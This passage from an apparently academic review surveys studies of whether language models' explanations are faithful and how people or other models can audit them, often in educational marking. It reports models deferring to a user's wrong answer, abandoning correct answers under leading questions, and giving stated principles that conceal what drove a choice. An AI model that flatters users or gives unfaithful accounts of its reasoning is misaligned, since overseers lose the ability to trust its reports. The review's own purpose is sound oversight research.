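All this assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each rule with the grid that came with it. They left out unclear rules and missing or malformed grids. Rule and grid matched in 92.4% to 98.1% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it saw text or pictures. They concluded that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

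The match shows only that the rule and the grid agree. Each model gave both in a single reply, after a reasoning stage that the reviewers did not assess. The model may have found the rule and applied it to get the grid, or it may have worked out the grid another way and then written a rule to fit. The reviewers would see a match either way. In the puzzle about the middle colour, the intended rule and Claude's odd one give the same grid, so a model could use one and state the other.

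A match between a model's stated rule and its grid is better evidence when the grid is wrong. If an unusual rule predicts every cell of an unusual wrong grid, the match is unlikely to be an accident. But a model can produce a wrong grid first and then describe it. Erlwanger had stronger evidence about Benny's decimals because he heard Benny's rule before setting new questions.

In a small additional experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ? in a related set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The symbols carry the same information about the puzzle, so a solver that attended only to shapes and positions should have done equally well on both versions. The drop makes shortcuts based on the digits a serious possibility. It does not show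 that Gemini sorted shapes by colour number, because unfamiliar symbols may be harder for a model to process, and this was a different model on different puzzles. The researchers thought of the experiment because they had noticed such shortcuts in the stated rules. Reading the explanations gave them a rival account of how a model solves the puzzles, which is worth testing even if the explanations turn out to be unfaithful.

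Their results also show that one explanation per question is too few, because a model may follow a different rule on the next run. They ran each model three times on the same 48 puzzles. Overall rates stayed much the same, but a model's rule fell into the same category in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of the puzzles.

### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

Beger and colleagues had to classify the rules from 5,760 model runs by hand, which few schools could do. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by asking experts for general criteria at the start and having a model do the scoring. For each of seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, a model drafted a list of criteria from the research literature and specialists corrected it. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that patients over 65 are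 at greater risk.

GPT-5-mini then splits each explanation into single claims and discards those that the input does not support or that do not help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and scores each group by whether it matches its criterion completely (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The final score is the average over all claims, with discarded claims counted as 0. For example, an explanation might claim that the patient is 72, has a fever, seems calm and is at risk of sepsis. The age might score 1 and the fever 0.5, because one symptom is not enough for the criterion. The other two claims would score 0, giving an average of 0.375.

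Havaldar and colleagues score explanations on expert alignment, which is whether the text mentions what a specialist would consider. They separate this from plausibility and faithfulness. A model could cite a patient's age because doctors usually do, even if it based its prediction on something else. When asked only for an answer with an explanation, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 0.91 on recognising emotions in online comments and 0.43 on sepsis.

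Expert alignment had little relation to accuracy in most comparisons, and the researchers suggest that today's best models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. This interpretation overlooks the difference between what a model's explanation mentions, which the alignment score measures, and what the model relied on.

The scoring also needs checking. Six of the researchers, all machine learning doctoral students trained by the specialists, reviewed a sample of the alignment scores and rated them 92% accurate on average, but their agreement with one another was only 0.41 (kappa). The specialists also reviewed some claims and mostly agreed with GPT-5-mini, though they found it weak on context. In a task about politeness, it gave full credit to the claim that "we" conveyed solidarity, although the word referred to an institution.

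None of the seven tasks involves teaching, but the approach would work there too. For a subtraction error, teachers might ask for a diagnosis that refers to the digits the pupil wrote, mentions any other error that could have produced them, and suggests another problem that would show which error the pupil is making. A high score would mean that the model writes the kind of diagnosis teachers want, regardless of how it reaches that diagnosis.

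### Human reasons as the standard

An auditor could compare the model's reasons with a human marker's instead of judging them against criteria. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, did this with 30 emails that American college students wrote in Chinese. Seven models and two certified examiners marked each email from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's marks agreed with each examiner's about as well as the examiners' marks agreed with each other (weighted kappas of 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.87 between the examiners).

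To compare the reasons, the researchers used a program to convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction. A score of 1 means they point exactly the same way. The researchers could compare the models with only one examiner, because the other's reasons were not available. The examiner they used had also prepared the models' instructions and examples, which could have made the models' reasons more similar to that examiner's.

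Hua and colleagues report that a model's reasons were consistently more similar to the examiner's when the two gave the same mark. Their averages show the opposite for six of the seven models, whose reasons were slightly more similar when the marks differed by one point. For one of the six, this result comes from a single email. GPT-4o's marks agreed best with this examiner's, but its reasons were among the least similar. When the marks matched, its reasons scored 0.45 for similarity, whereas those of o1 scored 0.60, even though o1's marks agreed much less closely with the examiner's overall.

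These differences may mean little with 30 emails. A more basic problem is that the researchers removed common words before comparing the texts, using a standard list that includes "not". This makes "The email does not answer the question" and "the email does answer the question" identical. The method measures whether two texts discuss similar things, so it can't show that they give the same reason or that either reason led to the mark.

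It also treats the examiner's reasons as the standard, but people's explanations may be unfaithful too. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) cites older research suggesting that markers often form an overall judgement first and justify it afterwards. The study examined 400 assessments by ten tutors, who had marked stories by secondary school pupils on ten criteria and highlighted passages as evidence. The tutor's identity accounted for 6.8% of the variation in marks, so it matters which examiner an auditor uses as the standard.

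Talsania and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the marks from the explanations. When they removed an important criterion such as description, the reconstructed score fell by about 25% on average. Removing highlighted passages made almost no difference, so they suggest that tutors may choose passages mainly to justify a mark they have already decided on.

That may be true of tutors, but the result follows largely from the formula. For each criterion, the formula takes the fraction of marks that the tutor awarded, counts it once for every highlighted passage, and averages. If a tutor gives a third of the marks for characters and highlights four passages, the formula averages one third four times and gets one third. Removing three of the passages leaves the average at one third, and it changes only if all four are removed. The method describes how an explanation is built, and Talsania and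 colleagues caution that it does not show what caused the marks.

### Checking the steps without the answer key

A reviewer who knows the right answer may forgive weak reasoning that leads to it. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) avoids this by having one model review another's reasoning without the answer key. The reviewing model checks whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the reasoning covers alternatives, and whether any argument about causes relies on more than correlation.

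In one test, a user confidently suggested the wrong answer, 50, to an arithmetic problem. The model worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50, explaining that it did so to align with the user's suggestion. The reviewing model pointed out the contradiction, and the first model changed its answer to 45. On 500 such problems, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the review raised it to 96.6%.

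This measures internal coherence, meaning whether the parts of an explanation fit together, which can be very different from faithfulness. In the arithmetic example, the first explanation was mathematically incoherent, but it may have been an accurate account of why the model wrote 50. A tidier explanation, with an invented reason for adding five, would have passed the check more easily, but the reader would have learned less from it.

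Coherent reasoning can also be wrong. In a harder test about cause and effect, Chang and Geng found 51 cases that no model got right under any form of review. The reasoning looked rigorous, but the wrong conclusion followed from steps that already contained the error.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. In one example, a reviewer politely mentioned the user's wrong figure of $11,403 and asked whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed a setup fee. The model then abandoned its correct answer of $9,500 and added a fee that wasn't in the problem. Human reviewers should therefore avoid leading questions when they ask a model about its explanation.

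The results also depend on which model acts as judge. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 assess the same responses from five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up 17.1% of its correct answers under criticism according to GPT-4o, but 33.3% according to GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as judge, its overall classification fell from the best of four categories to the worst, and two of the other models also moved to a worse category.

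## How accurately readers judge reasoning from its text

A reviewer can be good at one part of reading a model's reasoning and bad at another. Suppose a model gives a student zero for writing 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07, and a teacher reads its reasoning. The teacher could look for a mistake in the reasoning, use it to decide whether the zero is right, or identify which sentence led the model to attribute the student's error to decimal places. The teacher can check this grade by doing the sum, but with harder work a reader may have little evidence beyond the model's written reasoning.

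Researchers have tested these three skills separately, mostly on readers who were neither teachers nor specialists. People found mistakes well under favourable conditions. They were only a little better than chance at judging answers they could not check, and barely better than chance at telling which sentences mattered. Only the last skill bears directly on faithfulness.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

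Looking for mistakes in a trace checks whether it is valid, not whether it is faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people find errors in a model's written reasoning. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept 27 problems that it got right in every format. For nine of these, they planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Each participant read all six solutions to one problem, some with an error and some without. For each solution, participants picked the faulty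 step, said there was no error, or said they couldn't tell.

| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct solutions | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
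| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst. Participants most often said that errors were easiest to locate in the format that uses a series of smaller problems. In that format, they located most of the errors but also saw errors in a fifth of the correct solutions.

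The ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each participant judged one solution per format, so each row of the table comes from about 50 judgements, split between faulty and correct solutions. Finding 21 of 22 errors would give 95.5%, and 2 false alarms in 26 correct solutions would give 7.7%. Three more false alarms would have brought plain reasoning level with the plan format. The tests also differed between formats, because the factual problems had planted errors in only two of them.

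Participants saw six solutions to the same problem, so they could spot an error by comparing a faulty solution with a correct one. A reviewer normally can't do this, and neither can a teacher who reads a single explanation. The 95.5% is therefore best read as what people can achieve with short, plain reasoning in good conditions. An auditor who plants errors should report how often reviewers object to correct reasoning as well as how often they catch errors, since a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error. The final verdict has to allow for these false objections.

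Readers may check less carefully when the final answer is right. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reports a test of a model reader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had already labelled the errors. The model detected the errors in 93.5% of cases when the final answer was wrong, but in only 83% when it was right. Benny's faulty rule similarly happened to give the correct answer in 8 × .4 = 3.2. The paper advises question writers to check whether known errors would produce the right answer with the chosen numbers, and to change the numbers if they would.

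Experts can agree well on whether individual steps are correct. In *EngTrace* (2025), fifteen engineering experts labelled every step in models' solutions to engineering problems, with three experts for each branch of the subject. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 on steps and 0.97 on final answers. When they relabelled some of the solutions without seeing their earlier labels, the agreement between their old and new labels was 0.83.

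Lim and colleagues found much lower agreement when they instead asked participants which step most directly led to the answer. On a similar scale, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format. The comparison is imperfect because one study used students and the other used engineers. But it makes sense that the questions differ in difficulty, since engineering has rules for whether a step is correct and no such rules exist for which step mattered most.

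### Teachers and wrong scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. They recruited twelve people with teaching experience from Taiwanese universities, who watched twelve videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The raters then saw the system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers told them that the system could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberately false. Each false score differed from the system's real one by at least two points.

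The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores in the analysis and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. These catch rates are low for people who had already watched the video and scored it themselves. One likely reason is that their own scores did not agree very well (0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a score two points off may not have looked wrong.

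The planted scores had a limited effect. Raters changed their own score 21% of the time after seeing a planted one, and 17% after seeing one that was about right. In an audit, though, the reviewer's opinion of the model's output is the evidence, so missing an error in that output matters even if the reviewer would have marked the work correctly on their own.

Teaching experience was not enough for raters to catch an error in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that DNA is copied during the first stage of division, but it is copied beforehand. The AI system detected the mistake, while all twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

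### Judging an answer one cannot check

Palod and colleagues studied how explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

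One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The table's first column of figures shows recall, the share of right answers that people accepted.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
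|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

(A second table in the paper gives slightly different figures for recall, including 76.0% for the full trace.)

Guessing would give 50% overall, so no group did well. Adding arguments for and against was the only change that clearly led readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is why Palod and colleagues recommend it. The recommendation is sensible, and asking a model for the case against its own diagnosis takes little effort. But each group made only about 200 judgements. By a rough calculation that treats these as independent, chance alone could make two groups differ by up to ten percentage points overall, and the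 best groups beat the answer-only group by less than seven.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they read. This is a safer conclusion than the study's claim that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, which its figures don't support very well. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than the answer-only group, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Showing people an argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, which fits the claim a little better, but it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly fourteen.

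They also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, which matters more for a reasoning audit. Participants said yes most often for the arguments in favour (83.0%, compared with 56.5% for the full traces). But DeepSeek V3, which played no part in producing R1's answers, wrote those arguments afterwards.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants also rated R1's raw traces as harder to understand than summaries or after-the-fact explanations of them. A reviewer who prefers a summary or explanation may therefore do so only because it is easier to read.

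Subject knowledge seems to help more than any explanation. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of R1's answers correctly without seeing an explanation. Those who said they could not solve it judged 46.7% correctly without an explanation and between 51% and 59% with one.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from scans and a short description. The radiologists had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step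 reasoning.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did best. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the steps helped the radiologists notice when GPT-4 was wrong.

The comparison with the bare diagnosis gives little support to that conclusion, which would be encouraging for expert review. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw its steps, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time if they saw little or no explanation. The ranked list misled them more, and they followed its wrong first choices 63% to 80% of the time. These rates come from very few cases, since the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four of the twenty.

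Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. But the group had no significant advantage when the researchers included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format.

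The radiologists' acceptance of advice also depended little on whether the explanation was correct. When the advice included step-by-step reasoning and a correct diagnosis, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the explanation. That may be good medical practice, but it means an expert who accepts a model's conclusion has not necessarily checked its reasoning.

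### Reasoning written for the reader

A model could write traces that are easier to check than ordinary ones. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B divide its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a labelled goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it used, and could correct a single step without starting again.

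Schröppel compared a new format with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in an experiment with 80 people. Each checked four answers to school mathematics problems, two right and two wrong. The 37 people who saw the new format rated it easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they were no more accurate, judging 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the 43 people who saw ordinary reasoning. That difference was not statistically significant.

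Of the 37, 24 never recognised either wrong answer, compared with 19 of the 43 in the other group, although most adults can solve these word problems. The new format was about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the length may have cancelled out its benefits. As in the study by Lim and colleagues, people liked a structured format that did not help them find errors. To find out whether a layout helps reviewers, an auditor has to count the errors they catch, because the reviewers' impressions are a poor guide.

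### Signs of error in the wording

Text can contain signs of error that people miss. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues looked for such signs in the reasons models gave when labelling teachers' remarks from mathematics lessons. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sorted the remarks into categories such as restating a pupil's words or pressing a pupil for reasoning, and gave a short reason for each label. Trained mathematics educators had already labelled the same remarks, so the researchers knew which of the models' 30,300 labels were correct.

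They then trained a simple program to predict from the reason alone whether the label was correct. The program counted words, gave more weight to distinctive ones, and ignored their order. It was right 81.1% of the time on lessons not used in training. The published figures imply that calling every label correct would have been right about 54% of the time. The program did far better than people did in Palod and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks were very different.

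Some of this success may have little to do with the quality of the reasons. A reason that contains "verbatim" usually belongs to the label for restating, and if models get some labels right more often than others, the program can do well just by recognising the label. Programs trained on one category at a time cannot do this. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, they reached 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning and 0.46 for getting pupils to relate to one another's ideas. An expert would most want help with the last two, which depend more on what the teacher was trying to do.

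Ahtisham and colleagues found that reasons for wrong labels were usually longer and contained more tentative words such as "might", while reasons for correct labels contained more causal words such as "because". Causal words appeared about once every 550 words in reasons for correct labels and once every 830 in reasons for wrong ones. A typical reason was far shorter than that, so a reviewer could hardly use causal words to tell whether a label was correct.

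Tentative words can mislead too. In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro justifies a wrong label by describing a pupil's idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The researchers treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but here it is part of the pupil's idea.

Ahtisham and colleagues show that explanations can help a school decide which labels to recheck, but they state that they don't assume the explanations are faithful.

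### Telling which sentences mattered

A faithful trace should let a reader see what the answer depended on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a small part of this, whether people can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They used traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, another open model, had written for simple school mathematics problems. Their measure worked as follows:

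1. Choose a target sentence in the trace.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave the rest in place.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again, with randomness switched off.
4. Have another model rate how similar the old and new sentences are, from 0 to 10.

A rating of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers left out ratings in between.

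Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four sentences in a reasoning text had influenced a later target sentence. Exactly one had, and a hint showed how the target would begin if that sentence were removed. Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics did no better than others, and participants did no better on questions they spent longer on.

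Agreement among readers was also a poor guide to the right answer. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was right on 10 of those questions, or 40%. The paper's abstract gives 42%, but that would be 10.5 questions.

One of the paper's own examples shows a weakness in the measure, so these results may be weaker evidence against expert review than they seem. In the example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that repeats the facts of the problem, including the 60 metres, but the measure counts "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" as the correct choice.

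Deleting the facts had no effect, presumably because the model could still read them in the problem. Deleting the filler sentence led the model to start its next sentence differently, with a suggestion about what to find first. It could easily go on to mention the 60 metres and still reach the right total of 540. The measure detects a change in what the model writes next, even if the calculation stays the same. A reader who picked the facts was marked wrong despite having a reasonable idea of what the answer depended on.

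The 29% figure therefore shows that people are poor at predicting how a trace will continue after a deletion, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudge what an answer depends on. Testing that requires checking how the edit affects the answer, as some other experiments that edit traces do.

### The advantage of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer without deleting anything. They used a step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward). It is the change in the model's chance of reaching its final answer when the step is added:

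advantage = (chance of the same final answer after the step) − (chance just before the step)

To estimate a step's advantage, the researchers cut the trace just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times, and calculated the share of continuations that reached the original trace's final answer. They did the same from just after the step and subtracted the first share from the second. If 26 of the 50 continuations from before the step reached that answer and 47 of the 50 from after it did, the advantage would be 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

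The paper's main example is a model's reasoning trace for a competition geometry problem. In one sentence, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and would check. This had no effect on its chance of reaching the final answer. In a later sentence, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a point called A. That check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look much alike, so a reader would have little reason to think that only one of them mattered.

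A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Suppose a model is diagnosing the error in 53 − 17 = 46 and would almost always go on to work out 13 − 7 = 6. Writing that line does not change its chance of reaching the diagnosis, because it was going to write it anyway, but the diagnosis may depend on the result. Advantage identifies only the steps that made the outcome more or less likely.

Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in the main test, which used mathematics solutions by a small Qwen model. The researchers then tested whether other Qwen models could find these steps from the text. Some of these models worked only from instructions, while others, called critics, were trained on examples with known advantages.

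The best untrained judge reached only about a ninth of the highest score realistically possible on the main set of problems, and a sixth on another set. The researchers worked out this maximum because each advantage is an estimate, so even a perfect reader could not get full marks.

Training helped a lot with responses that ended in a wrong answer, where critics reached about half of the possible score, but they reached only 10% to 20% with responses that ended in a right answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better critics were surest about, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses to the main problems, but only 8% to 16% were in right ones.

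Even the better result may overstate how well the critics judged reasoning. In wrong responses, the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its final answer, and a critic can learn to pick that step without understanding the reasoning. If a marking tool is any good, most of its marks will also be correct, so reviewers will usually be reading reasons for correct marks, and the critics learned least from the text when the response was right.

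Sometimes no step matters much because the answer is nearly settled before the reasoning starts. When the small Qwen model used its longer "thinking" mode, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. In a separate test on 100 stories about moral disputes, adding a hint that suggested an answer reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. A marking model that can see another examiner's mark might likewise write reasoning that has almost no effect on its own mark.

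### The missing test with teachers

Levy and colleagues tested people, but with a measure that can give credit for choosing filler. Du and colleagues used a better measure but tested models as readers. Neither study included teachers, and the studies that did use experts asked them about correctness. Engineers judged steps, radiologists made diagnoses, and people with teaching experience judged scores.

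Some researchers ask experts about faithfulness directly. For *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), expert evaluators assessed traces from a chemistry model called ether0. Their instructions defined a trace as faithful if the model had reached its answer from the trace alone, without sudden leaps of judgement. A chemist can spot a leap by reading the trace but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, cannot tell from reading it whether the model used it to reach the answer.

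In a fairer test, an auditor could give teachers a model's reasoning about a pupil's error, such as 53 − 17 = 46, and ask them to mark the sentence that did most to settle the diagnosis. The auditor would then restart the model many times from just before and just after each sentence to measure how much that sentence changed the diagnosis. This requires a model whose raw trace is available and which can continue from any point in it, so products that show only a summary couldn't be tested. The test would also need many diagnoses, including some that the model got wrong and some that could plausibly have gone either way, because no sentence settles a diagnosis that was certain from the start.

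Without results from such a test, nobody knows how often teachers identify the decisive sentence correctly. They know which features of a pupil's work ought to settle a diagnosis, which might make them more accurate than the critics, or less accurate if it leads them to choose the sentence that would have convinced them.

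## Changing the question to test the explanation

People are poor at telling from an explanation what a model relied on, but they can use the explanation to predict what the model will do next. A prediction test checks whether that prediction holds. For example, a model might tell a teacher that a word problem is too hard for a class of nine-year-olds because it takes two steps. If that is how it decides, it should also call other two-step problems too hard, and the auditor can ask about several of them. Erlwanger tested Benny's rule for fractions this way, and separating items serve the same purpose.

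A cue test can expose influences on a model's answer that its explanation leaves out. The auditor adds a detail to the question that should not affect the answer, such as a note that another teacher found the problem too hard. If the model's answer changes, the auditor checks whether the explanation mentions the added detail. Prediction tests can expose a different problem, in which the model gives reasons that it does not follow.

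### Predicting the next answer

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues turned the prediction test into a measurement they call counterfactual simulatability. A counterfactual here is a changed version of the original question, and simulating the model means predicting how it would answer. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too, even though they can't.

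In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no. The BLT explanation was coherent and factually correct, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would have passed it.

The measurement has four steps:

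1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other models write related questions that the explanation should help to answer.
3. People read the explanation and decide which answer it implies for each related question, if any.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers count the matches.

The resulting score is called precision:

precision = (matching answers) / (related questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

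On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards, so reasoning first gave no clear advantage. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues had models explain why the answer they had not chosen was right, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

They also asked people how plausible each explanation was. Among explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). The plausibility ratings were reasonably consistent, with a correlation of 0.39 between raters. This directly supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that readers may learn little about the model from a convincing explanation.

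The hardest step is deciding what an explanation implies. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. People in the study disagreed about whether this implies an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did because it suggests comparing lifespans, while others thought it didn't because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told people to follow the explanation where it applied and to fill any gaps with common knowledge.

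However, the model may not share that knowledge. If it explains that omnivores can use chopsticks and then says that pigs cannot, it may be ignoring its own reason, or it may not know that pigs are omnivores. Chen and colleagues thought it too laborious to check the model's knowledge for every question. This check is much easier in a narrow subject. If a model's diagnosis of a subtraction error depends on 13 − 7, the auditor can ask the model for 13 − 7 in a separate conversation.

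### Whether the explanation helps the prediction

High precision does not prove that the explanation helped. If a model usually answers correctly, anyone who knows the subject can predict most of its answers without reading the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by predicting each answer twice. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and the changed question. It predicts the new answer once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

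gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Most of the changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in one or two details, such as a patient's age. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. This is some of the best evidence that explanations from recent models contain information about how the models decide.

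There is also evidence that a single explanation can mislead badly. For the ten models reported in detail, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle does not mention gender, and only the second question shows that gender mattered.

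Language models are inexpensive to use as predictors, but their predictions may not depend on the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how smaller programs would classify texts, for example by the profession of the person described. They chose the texts so that the smaller program was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct class would therefore match the program 50% of the time. Yet predictors that were given only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts, so they must have shared many of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

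An earlier method replaced the class names with labels such as "Class 1" so that predictors couldn't solve the task themselves. Poché and colleagues showed that the best-scoring "explanation" under this method just revealed which profession each label stood for and said nothing about how the program worked. They recommend including more of the program's errors and adding a deliberately empty explanation of this kind for comparison. An auditor of a marking model should likewise include questions that the model gets wrong, because a predictor can't predict its answers to those just by knowing the subject.

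Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, started from mistakes that models made on ordinary requests. A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. With the original names, Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30.

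Karvonen and colleagues also have useful rules for reading such results. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the frequency moved by 15 or less. They left out anything in between. A trivial edit can also change an output for no apparent reason, such as by switching a character's name from Sarah to Anna, so an auditor should also try edits that the explanation implies will have no effect. Even after these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues do not treat their final explanations as the truth, since many are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

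### Asking the question both ways round

Some contradictions can be found without judging what an explanation implies. If a model answers yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", at least one answer is wrong. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures of language models are hard or impossible to detect except by comparing answers to related questions, because each answer can look coherent by itself.

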